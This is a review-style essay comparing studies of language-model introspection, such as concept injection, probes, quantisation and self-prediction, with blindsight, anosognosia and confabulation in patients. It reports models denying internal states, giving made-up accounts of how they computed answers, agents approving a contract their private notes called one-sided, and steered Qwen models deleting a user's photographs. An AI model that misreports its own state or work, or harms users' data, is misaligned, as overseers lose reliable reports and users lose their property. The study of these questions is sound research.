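Campion, Latto and Smith's objection to blindsight applies here too. The model was strongly biased towards approving its answers, so it may have needed more evidence to call an answer wrong than to replace it. One graded signal with two cut-offs could therefore produce the whole pattern. The verdict also varied in strength, and among wrong answers the gap between the probabilities of "yes" and "no" predicted which ones the model would change, with an area under the curve of 0.907.

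### Probes and sweating palms

Skin conductance, like a probe's output, is measured by someone else, and the patient need not know about it. But Bauer did not have to train his instrument to recognise the right name, because the patient's nervous system had already distinguished it from the others and produced a bodily reaction. A probe has to be trained on marked answers that the researcher supplies, and the fitting procedure determines what it reads from the model.

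The skin response does not show that the information was available for naming faces. *Unconscious knowledge* cites a double dissociation between patients with prosopagnosia and patients with damage to the ventromedial part of both frontal lobes, which suggests that conscious recognition and the skin response depend on partly different processes. Evidence from learning strengthens the case for covert recognition. Pitcher and colleagues note that patients with prosopagnosia learned true pairs of faces and names faster than false ones, so the information affected what they did.

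Token probabilities match skin conductance more closely than probes do, because the model produces them itself, they need no training on marked answers, and they determine which words the model is likely to write. In Gemma 3 4B, the spread of the first token's probabilities had an AUROC2 of 0.701, while stated confidence was near chance. This gap is smaller than the probe's, but it is better evidence that the model itself had the information.

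Bauer's test also concerned the right answer, not the patient's judgement of his own answers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test. When a model had picked the wrong value from about 50 candidates, a probe on its last layer identified the right one 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Question difficulty can't explain this, since knowing that a question is hard doesn't reveal the answer. The result doesn't show whether the model could have used the information.

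"Implicit knowledge" is therefore too strong a name for what a probe finds. The term refers to knowledge that shows in performance, and a probe's predictions are not the model's performance. "Decodable information" describes the accuracy signals in Gemma 3 4B and Miao and Ungar's models without assuming that the models use them. To justify the stronger name, researchers would need to alter the accuracy signal rather than the direction that controls stated confidence. If the model then checked, revised or withheld more of its answers while stating the same confidence, it would be acting on knowledge that it did not report.

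## Reports checked against known internal causes

When a model says it is 90% sure of an answer, researchers can check whether the answer was right. It is harder to check whether the statement reflects anything inside the model, because they don't know the model's internal state in advance. In concept injection, researchers create a known state by adding a chosen pattern to the model's activations, then ask whether the model notices anything. Experimenters cannot put a chosen thought into a patient's brain, so language models are better suited than people to this kind of test.

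Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used the method on Anthropic's Claude models. For the concept "bread", it works like this:

1. Give the model the request "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average activations for the same request about other words. This leaves a list of numbers, v, that represents bread in particular.
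3. In a new conversation, tell the model that an experimenter can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half the trials.
4. At one layer, replace the activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the injection.
5. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

The prompt is the same with and without the injection, so a model that relied only on the prompt could not tell the two kinds of trial apart.

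### Claude's hits and false alarms

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model said it had noticed a thought before it mentioned the concept, then named the concept correctly. The order matters because injecting the pattern for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread", so a model that began with "I am thinking about" might finish the sentence correctly without having noticed anything. This effect doesn't as easily explain why a model would say "yes" first, since the pattern for bread has no obvious link to that word.

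Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one. An underlying false-alarm rate of 3% could still produce that result by chance, but even at that rate, 20% hits would give a d′ of about 1. The reports therefore contained information about whether an injection had taken place.

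An injection might make a model say "yes" more often, whatever the question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answered "no", and it did not say "yes" any more often. Random patterns had to be far stronger before the model noticed any, and it then noticed only 9 in 100. Smaller models may fail the test with unrelated questions. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections that pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards "yes" on the question about thoughts pushed it just as reliably towards "yes" on questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?"

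Claude failed most of its trials. In one, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", and it influenced Opus 4.1's reply even though the model denied detecting it: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

### A signal that fades before the answer

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found a more systematic form of this denial in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model built for programming. They injected a concept while the model processed a first exchange, which they had written in advance, and stopped the injection before asking about it. Any trace of the injection could then remain only in the intermediate results that the model stores for earlier tokens.

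When the researchers asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, it almost always answered "no". They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step of turning activations into word probabilities to earlier layers. The injection covered layers 21 to 42 of 64. A difference between injected and ordinary trials emerged at about layer 48 and peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%. That probability dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

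The researchers also tried giving the model a document before the question. The document explained how later tokens can draw on earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The table shows the average probability of "yes" over nine concepts. If we treat these probabilities as rates, we can calculate sensitivity and criterion from them.

| | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" after injection | d′ | c |
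|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.13 | 2.8 |
| Question with document | 0.8% | 39.9% | 2.15 | 1.3 |

If the document had only made the model more willing to say "yes", d′ would have stayed at 0.13. At that sensitivity, a model that said "yes" to 39.9% of injections would also say "yes" on 35% of ordinary trials, but this model did so on 0.8%. If these figures are taken at face value, the document changed the model's sensitivity as well as its criterion.

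The figure of 0.13 is unreliable, though, because both rates are so close to zero. A model gives a small probability to almost any plausible word, and 0.2% may be no more than that. If so, a model with a d′ of 2.15 all along and an extremely strict criterion of about 4.2 would produce the same two rates. The calculation shows that the document did not merely make an insensitive model say "yes", but it can't rule out that the document relaxed the criterion of an already sensitive model, which the middle layers also suggest.

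The wording of the question also mattered a great deal. Without any document, average accuracy on injected and ordinary trials was 50% for the original question and 68% when the researchers asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". Adding a page of meaningless Latin raised accuracy on the new question to 84%, the best result overall. But the model could answer that question from the concept itself, without detecting that anyone had put it there.

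Injection hardly affected the model's answers to plain factual questions, and random noise of the same size had almost no effect on its reports. But injection did change the model's answers to questions that often mislead it, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. Some of the effect may therefore come from a general disturbance that matters most when the model is unsure.

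In a further test, the model had to identify which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. It answered by choosing a number from a shuffled list, so a tendency to write the concept's name would not help. With the document, its choices at layer 62 carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. It identified "programming" almost every time but also chose it for many other concepts, and it hardly ever identified "cats" or "bread".

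The document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, whose accuracy fell from 75% to 38%. With the document, Llama answered "yes" on 97% of ordinary trials. These figures imply that it answered "yes" after only about 73% of injections, so an injection made it less likely to report one. In Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy with the document was 89%, but several unrelated documents worked about as well. Information about introspection therefore does not correct denial in every model.

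### Where the "no" comes from

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the process in Gemma 3 27B. Normally, a group of "gate" features promotes the answer "no". Many other features in the layers just after the injection each respond to particular kinds of disturbance, and together they turn the gates down. When the researchers restored the gates to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

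The same change had much less effect on the model's ability to name the concept. The researchers tested this by starting the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought". The change reduced how often the model then named the right concept from 58% to 46%. Detecting an injection and naming the concept therefore seem to depend on largely different parts of the model.

A general push towards "yes" can't fully explain the detections. If injecting a pattern simply made "yes" more likely, injecting its opposite should make "no" more likely. Yet for 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection both when the researchers injected the difference between the two concepts' patterns and when they injected the reverse of that difference.

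Before its assistant training, Gemma answered "yes" about 40% of the time whether or not there had been an injection. Another model, OLMo, became able to distinguish the two cases when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse replies, but not when they trained it only on examples of good replies.

Macar and colleagues suspected that models also learn to deny having thoughts. When they removed an activation pattern linked to refusing requests, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The rates after removal give a d′ of about 1.8. A model with that sensitivity and a hit rate of 10.8% would have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which is hard to distinguish from the observed 0%. Removing the pattern may therefore have changed only the model's criterion for reporting a detection. This agrees with the researchers' view that the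 ability was already there, but it suggests that the original model was cautious about reporting injected thoughts rather than unaware of them.

### A real alarm with a guessed cause

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can detect that something has happened without knowing what. They injected 821 concepts into two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At its best layer, Qwen reported an injection on 54% of coherent trials and Llama on 32%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 trials, and Llama gave none in 50.

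Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partly recognised the concept, we would instead expect near misses, such as "river" for "ocean".

Qwen's correct guesses also came late, up to about 43 words into its reply depending on the layer, while its wrong guesses came about 12 words in. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept far less often if the injection was at a later layer. The continuing injection often seems to produce the correct name by gradually pushing the model toward writing that word.

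Lederman and Mahowald think that, for the same reason, the list of nine concepts proves only that a trace of the injected concept survives, not that the model recognises the trace as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where it passed that test, it answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often when asked about an injection into itself, so it did detect some injections, but the hit rate overstates how many.

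### Tampering or something odd

In the standard experiment, every injected trial is also unusual. A model that can detect only that something is unusual will therefore score the same as one that can detect that someone has changed its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated these possibilities with trials in which they gave the model an unusual prompt, saying that it was obsessed with some concept, but did not directly change its activations.

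Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma 3 27B both detected real injections with few false alarms on ordinary trials, but they also reported injections on many trials with odd prompts. These false alarms alone are weak evidence against the models, because the only other answer available was that nothing had happened. When the researchers added an option for tampering with the text, the models still could not tell injection from tampering. Llama was close to chance and mostly chose injection, while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened.

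Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting oddness in general. They also argue that even a perfect score would not prove self-monitoring. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too large could be accurate without representing anything about itself.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reject this contrast between detecting an anomaly and introspecting. They count a report as introspective if it depends on the internal change, does not rely on text the model has already written, and does more than put the injected concept into words. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own state as such.

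Zou and colleagues also used a harder task, in which they injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in the prompt, or at none, and the model had to say which. A general tendency to say "yes" doesn't help on this task. Gemma 3 12B found the right position on 66% of injected trials, Qwen3-4B on 54% and Llama-3.1-8B on 44%, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. These results are for concepts the researchers had selected because the models located them well.

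Two controls make it less likely that the models were responding to any oddity. Accuracy was below chance with random patterns of the same size, and it was also low when the researchers put the concept's word in the text instead of injecting the concept. This partly answers Singh and colleagues, but a stray word is a much milder disturbance than a prompt that tells the model it has an obsession. Lindsey had also found that Claude models could copy a sentence correctly while naming a concept injected into the same tokens, so they did not simply mistake the injection for text.

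Zou and colleagues found separate groups of attention heads for the two parts of the task. Some heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two later heads helped select which position it reported. When the researchers reset the middle-layer heads to their state without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even when the later heads still carried information about the position.

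### Pain states that change behaviour

Other researchers had found an activation pattern that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added this pattern to Llama and Qwen models while they did ordinary tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. These experiments don't show whether the models feel pain.

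Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials with the pattern. In its standard form, it answered in all 17,640 reports that nothing had changed. Yet in every model, a linear probe on the activations just before the report distinguished pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy.

The pattern also affected the choices of Qwen2.5-32B and of a version that other researchers had trained to stop denying feelings. When the models had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, they deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain pattern and 16% to 29% of trials with a sadness pattern of the same size.

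"Pain" may not be the best name for the pattern. It made Llama write about guilt and worthlessness, never physical pain, so a model might reasonably hesitate to choose that label, but this can't explain why Qwen kept answering that nothing had changed. Ferrara got similar results at moderate strength with the pattern still active while the model answered, so asking the question too late can't be the only explanation either.

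After training on 80 tasks, the models could report the state. They named the right condition on all or nearly all of 40 new tasks, although the text was the same in every condition. But they did not learn to describe their own states in general. In a further test, models trained on six patterns named those six correctly but almost never named new ones, and they often reported sadness as pain.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) had found the same gap between probes and reports earlier in the year. Eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters did no better than chance at saying whether someone had altered their computation. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same answer, but it was less confident when there had been an alteration, so its confidence partly distinguished the two cases (area under the curve 0.647).

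These negative results are hard to compare with the positive ones because the models, patterns and questions differ. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results show that the question can matter a lot, so a model that reports nothing under several wordings might still report something under another. However, Ferrara tried eight ways of asking in the smaller models without success.

### How well this matches blindsight

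Qwen-32B is the closest match to GY, a patient with blindsight. Both deny something about which they hold information, and their denials depend on how the question is worded. Qwen-32B did much better when asked about a salient concept than about an injected thought. The objection that the denials may only reflect caution in answering applies to both.

GY chose the right answer when he had to guess, but Qwen-32B did not show comparable performance. The best evidence that it had the information comes from researchers reading its middle layers, and much of the signal was gone by the time it reached the output. Gemma could often name a concept after the researchers wrote "yes" on its behalf, but this is a poor substitute for a forced choice because the injection itself makes the model more likely to name the concept.

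The comparison that Azzopardi and Cowey made with GY would be a better test. A researcher would inject a concept into one of two messages, ask the model which message had the injection, and compare the model's d′ on this forced choice with its d′ on an ordinary yes/no question. If the forced-choice d′ was more than √2 times the yes/no d′, a steady but strict criterion could not explain the model's denials.

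The pain study is less like blindsight. Ferrara removed the option of answering "nothing" for the smaller models, and their choices still did not move towards pain. This is closer to Bauer's patient with prosopagnosia, who also failed when he had to choose. But an influence on behaviour is not necessarily knowledge. Adding a pattern to a model's activations can directly change what it does, much as a drug can make someone irritable, without giving it any information to report.

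### Explanations that do not match the computation

Noticing a state is different from explaining how one reached an answer. Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When asked how it had done this, Claude described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, as taught in schools.

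The researchers did not find the sequence of steps that Claude described in its explanation, though their tracing method uses a simplified stand-in for the model and may have missed something. Lindsey also notes that models can misdescribe how they calculate.

People also give false explanations of their own behaviour without meaning to deceive anyone, which psychologists call confabulation. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S., whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. The researchers showed a chicken's claw to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. He then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the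 chicken shed.

Healthy people do something similar. In a 1977 review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the pair on the far left, but said they had chosen based on the quality of the fabric. When asked whether position could have affected their choice, they said no.

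Nisbett and Wilson also asked outsiders to guess what had influenced people in one of their experiments. The outsiders' guesses closely matched the participants' own explanations, and neither group identified the real influences. This suggests that the participants, like the outsiders, were relying on general ideas about why people do things.

Claude's account of addition fits this result well. Anyone asked to guess how a person added 36 and 59 would probably describe carrying the 1, and Claude has learned from many texts that explain addition this way. It could give the same explanation without any access to its own computation. Unlike Claude, a person who adds two numbers on paper can usually describe the steps correctly, because they followed them deliberately.

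The split-brain comparison is weaker. The speaking half of P.S.'s brain could not receive the information it needed because surgeons had cut the connection. Claude has no such cut, so its later tokens can use stored results from earlier ones, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues showed that traces of an earlier internal state can survive in those results. Claude may never have learned to use such traces to explain arithmetic, since training on human explanations rewards the schoolbook answer.

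The guesses about injected concepts are a simpler kind of confabulation. Lederman and Mahowald compare them to Nisbett and Wilson's findings because the model detects a real event and then makes up its content. But a guess such as "apple" does not explain anything, while P.S. and the shoppers gave reasons that made sense of what they had done. Claude's descriptions of injected thoughts are closer to those explanations. Opus 4.1 called one thought "overly intense". Lindsey could not verify this detail and suspects the model may have invented it.

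Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles a study of choice blindness in which Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Many people did not notice, and some gave reasons for a choice they had never made. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally said it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that word, Claude tended to accept the word as its own.

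Claude noticed the substitution by default, unlike many of Johansson's participants, although an irrelevant word is much easier to notice than a different face. The effect of the injection also shows that Claude's answer depended partly on its earlier activations, as well as the text. Claude used real evidence to recognise its own words, but an experimenter could forge that evidence.

The same approach could test Claude's explanation of addition. Researchers could disable the path that works out the last digit, or make Claude use a different method, and then ask again how it got the answer. If Claude still described carrying the 1, its explanation would not depend on the computation it was supposed to describe.

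## Unawareness of impairment in patients and in degraded models

An injected concept disappears when the experimenter stops adding it, but a stroke can change the brain permanently, and some patients do not notice what they have lost. In 1914 Joseph Babinski introduced the word anosognosia for patients who were paralysed on the left side and unaware of it. McGlynn and Schacter (1989), in *Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes*, describe a woman whose doctors had monitored her for some time before her stroke and saw no other mental change after it. She could recount how she had fallen and been unable to get up, and remarked, "It is curious, it is as if I had been paralysed". She was still unaware of her paralysis when she died 20 days later.

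General confusion may explain some cases, though not hers. In one series of ten patients, all had severe intellectual impairment, and they became aware of their deficits as their minds cleared. Babinski described patients who knew they were paralysed but did not seem to mind, which he called anosodiaphoria. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) applies the term to AI agents that accurately described in their private notes how one-sided a contract was, but approved it in their joint report.

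### Scoring what a patient does not know

The simplest score comes from an interview. Patients score 0 if they mention the paralysis when asked an open question about their health, 1 if they mention it only when asked about the strength of their limbs, 2 if they admit it only after the examiner demonstrates it, and 3 if they never admit it. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* points out two weaknesses. Patients in severe pain may mention the pain first even though they know about the paralysis, and patients who have been interviewed several times may learn the expected answers without becoming more aware.

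Another method compares the patient's rating of their own abilities with a caregiver's. In the VATA-M, both look at drawings of twelve everyday tasks that need two hands or two legs, and rate on a four-point scale how well the patient could do each one. The score is the sum of the differences between their ratings. If the patient's rating is one point more optimistic on every task, the score is 12, which counts as moderate anosognosia. The test also includes one-handed tasks and impossible ones, to identify patients whose answers make no sense.

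The VATA-M uses drawings, so it suits patients who have trouble with language, as many people with damage to the left side of the brain do. On this test, 40% of 33 such patients showed signs of anosognosia, more than interviews had suggested. Estimates for patients with damage to the right side range from 15% to 54%, depending on the method.

A third test separates knowledge of tasks from knowledge of oneself. Patients saw drawings of two tasks, such as combing one's hair and folding a sheet of paper in half, and said which was harder. They did this as well as healthy people. But when asked which task would be harder for them in their present state, 31% of 73 patients with brain damage gave distorted answers.

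### Partial awareness

Patients can be aware of one deficit and unaware of another. McGlynn and Schacter cite a 76-year-old woman, described in 1937, who knew that her memory was very poor and her left arm was paralysed, but denied that her left leg was paralysed. It is more common for patients to know about the leg but not the arm. The two patterns together form a double dissociation, which makes it unlikely that anosognosia is always the failure of one general faculty. A single interview is weak evidence for either pattern, though, because patients' awareness can change from moment to moment.

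Some patients deny their paralysis but act as if they knew about it. Examiners can test for this by asking a patient to lift a tray of glasses. Someone who expects both hands to work will hold the tray at both ends, while someone who expects to use only one will support it in the middle. In another test, the examiner pretends to inject the paralysed arm with an anaesthetic, then asks whether it can move. This gives a patient who only wants to hide the paralysis an excuse to admit it.

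Other behaviour suggests that the brain still plans movements of the paralysed arm. When patients with anosognosia drew lines with the healthy hand while trying to draw circles with the paralysed one, their lines became oval, as they do in people who can move both hands. Patients may therefore mistake a plan to move for a movement.

Some patients recover awareness by watching themselves. In 2009 Fotopoulou and colleagues reported that a patient with severe anosognosia recognised the paralysis after seeing a video replay of an examination. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* found that treatments based on video and self-observation improved awareness, perhaps because they let patients judge their movements from the outside. But according to *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, awareness can fluctuate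 during such treatment and patients may give inconsistent answers.

### Memory loss and metamemory tests

Unawareness of memory loss is common in Alzheimer's disease. Cosentino and Stern (2005), in *Metacognitive Theory and Assessment in Dementia*, cite estimates of its prevalence as high as 81%, depending on the criteria and the severity of the disease. Studies disagree about whether unawareness increases with severity, and Cosentino and Stern think that subjective measures are part of the reason.

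One measure of unawareness compares a patient's self-rating with a caregiver's rating of the patient. A patient who reports serious memory problems will still count as unaware if a relative reports far worse ones, even though the relative may be mistaken. Cosentino and Stern therefore recommend metamemory tests, which psychologists developed for healthy people. These tests compare a person's predictions with their own test results.

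In a judgement-of-learning task, people study a list and predict how likely they are to recall each item later. In a feeling-of-knowing task, they predict whether they will recognise an answer they have just failed to recall. Researchers then calculate how closely the predictions match the results, item by item.

An item-by-item score removes the relative from the calculation, but it can miss the kind of unawareness that worries doctors most. A patient could expect to recall seven words out of ten, recall only two, and still get a perfect score because she was more confident about those two than about the other eight. The score measures only her metacognitive sensitivity, so a full test of anosognosia must also measure calibration.

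A feeling-of-knowing task has a further problem, because it covers only items that the person failed to recall. Healthy people fail mostly on the hard items, while patients also fail on easy ones, so the two groups make predictions about different sets of questions.

### Asking models about their own precision

*Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) tested whether language models detect their own quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer binary digits to save memory. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit weight 256 and a 4-bit weight 16, so quantisation makes most weights slightly wrong. The study compared 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. It used three quantisation methods: simple rounding; GPTQ, which adjusts other weights to offset the rounding errors; and AWQ, which protects the weights that matter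 most.

They asked each copy whether anything had modified it, whether its weights were quantised, and how many bits they had (16, 8 or 4). Each question came in 240 versions, with the options in different orders, and the copies had to answer without reasoning first. In a second condition, they showed each copy its own reply to an ordinary question before asking these questions. This was the counterpart of showing patients a video of themselves.

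The models could not report their state in either condition. The 8-bit copies answered much as the 16-bit ones did. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantisation more often, but Llama and Qwen3-32B hardly changed, and the results varied widely between quantisation methods.

The researchers then looked for traces of quantisation that the models might have used. They gave texts written by the three copies to the 16-bit model and trained a linear probe on its activations to identify which copy wrote each text. The probe was right just under 40% of the time, against 33% by chance. For Gemma, it identified 48% of the 4-bit texts but only 30% of the 8-bit ones. This explains why the second condition didn't help, since a quantised model's text looks almost the same as the original's, whereas a video shows an arm lying still.

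By contrast, when all three copies processed the same prompts, a probe on the last token's activations identified the copy almost perfectly from the first layer onwards. Its accuracy stayed above 80% even in the last third of the model. Izawa and colleagues conclude that the models contain a clear sign of their own quantisation but have no mechanism for reading it.

However, the probe had the advantage of being trained on the activations of all three copies, while each copy has only its own. Suppose three bathroom scales add 0, 0.3 and 1 kilogram to every weight. Someone who has tried all three can learn to tell them apart, but the owner of one scale cannot tell from its readings that it is wrong. A quantised model likewise has no record of its earlier activations to compare with its present ones. The result therefore fits Schacter's missing-information account at least as well as his lost-connection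 account.

### Teaching models the right answer

Training on text helped only when the model could compare texts. After training, the 16-bit model identified the precision of the copy that wrote a single text 35% to 39% of the time. When given texts from all three copies and asked which came from the copy with a given precision, it was right about 62% of the time, mainly because it could recognise the 4-bit text.

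Training on activations seemed to work much better. The researchers trained a single LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights) and attached it to all three copies of a model. The copies received identical prompts, so only differences in their activations could indicate the right answer. Within 600 training steps, the copies named their precision correctly more than 90% of the time, and they later reached 100%, even on wordings not used in training. As a check, the researchers attached the adapter to three identical 16-bit copies with different labels, and accuracy stayed at chance.

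But the adapter had learned to recognise the particular method, GPTQ with weights in groups of 128. When the researchers attached it to 8-bit copies made by the other two methods, the copies always answered "16-bit". Accuracy also fell sharply when GPTQ used a different group size, and training on both GPTQ and AWQ did not solve the problem. The trained models also became more likely to call themselves abnormal or quantised when running at 16-bit precision.

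The models resemble the patient who learns the right answers from repeated interviews. They learned which label went with which pattern of activations, but showed little sign of learning to recognise quantisation itself.

### Whether there was a deficit to notice

Izawa and colleagues asked the models about their substrate, the physical or numerical basis of their computation, but anosognosia concerns ability. A patient who knows that his arm won't move is aware of his deficit, even if he doesn't know which part of his brain the stroke damaged. Similarly, a model could know that it had become worse at mathematics without knowing how many bits each of its weights has.

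Many of the quantised copies also had little or no deficit. The table shows their scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions.

| Model | 16-bit score | Change with 8-bit GPTQ | Change with 4-bit GPTQ | Largest drop with any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −2.8 (4-bit rounding) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 | +0.1 | −4.3 | −6.5 (4-bit rounding) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 | −0.2 | −2.8 | −25.5 (4-bit AWQ) |
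| Qwen3-32B | 69.1 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −43.3 (4-bit rounding) |

An 8-bit GPTQ copy is barely impaired, so if it reported no loss of ability, it would be right. The probes and the first adapter relied on GPTQ, so the most striking results concern these copies.

The last column is closer to anosognosia. With 4-bit rounding, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 69.1 to 25.8, and even at 8 bits, AWQ lowered Gemma's score by 18.8 points. But the main self-report results are averaged over the quantization methods, so they mix answers from these badly damaged copies with answers from nearly intact ones. Qwen3-32B's averaged self-reports hardly changed at 4 bits, which hints that the damaged copy was unaware of its state. A direct test would be to ask that copy how well it expected to do.

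### A closer test

Such a test would compare a model's predicted score with its actual score, before and after damage. The comparison before damage is needed because an undamaged model may already be overconfident. Suppose a model predicts that it will get 80% of a set of questions right but gets 70%. A researcher then damages it so that it gets only 40%.

| | Predicted | Actual | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
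| Before damage | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| After damage, if the model notices | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| After damage, if the model does not notice | 80% | 40% | 40 points |

Both damaged models are overconfident, but only the second is more overconfident than it was before the damage. The measure of unawareness is the increase in the overestimate, which is 0 points for the first model and 30 for the second.

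The damage has to impair the model's ability but leave it able to give a rating. Roll and colleagues' lesions would suit this, since researchers can vary their severity, and the symptoms were similar whether the lesions replaced weights with zero or with their average. A researcher could increase the damage in small steps and stop before the model fell into repetition loops.

An aware model would lower its predictions mainly for the questions it could no longer answer. Lower predictions alone would not show awareness, because damage might make the model give lower numbers in general. The researcher should therefore include questions that the damage does not affect, much as the VATA-M includes one-handed tasks.

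The undamaged model should also take a harder test on which it scores 40%. If it predicted a lower score on the harder test, but the damaged model did not predict a lower score on the original one, the damaged model's failure would be in judging its own state rather than difficulty in general. The researcher could also ask the model which of two questions is harder for most models and which is harder for itself, as in the test with pairs of drawings.

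The closest equivalent of the video would be to show the damaged model its own answers with the mistakes marked, then ask it for a new prediction. Izawa and colleagues showed models their own text, but nothing in it indicated a problem.

### Predictions by undamaged models

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) compared predicted and actual success in undamaged models. Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their chance of completing each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. All were overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would not. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

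Models take account of how hard a task looks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their success at command-line tasks from the descriptions alone. All of them lowered their predictions for the harder of two sets, but by 2 to 3 points less than their success rates fell. On the harder set, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 15 points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 41. A damaged model would have no such clue that its performance had dropped, because the questions would look the same as before.

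Some patients discover their paralysis only when they try to move, which clinicians call emergent awareness. A comparable test for a model is whether its estimate of its chance of success becomes more accurate as it works. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate after every step of 499 software repair tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

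Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 harder repair tasks to three models that newer ones have since surpassed. After each attempt, a second copy of the same model inspected the repair and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Estimated success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
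| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

When the second copy assessed unfinished work instead, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The estimates fell at least as much on tasks that succeeded, so the drop is not good evidence of growing awareness of failure. *Last Step Matters* (2026) also found that confidence fell on long tasks, from an average of 77% at the halfway point to 65% at the end, while only 31% of the attempts succeeded.

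Asking the second copy to look for bugs lowered its estimates. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad repairs, so the copy became more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad repairs, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The models overestimated another model's repairs as well as their own, so their overconfidence was not anosognosia, which is unawareness of one's own impairment. GPT rated its own repairs more highly than another model's, but Gemini rated GPT's more highly than its own.

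### Learning from failure

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failing. They offered each model nine programming contracts, one at a time, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose tasks so that the model could complete about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation.

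Every model's predicted success remained above 50% after this experience. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half, which raised its profits. It did not get better at telling which contracts it could complete.

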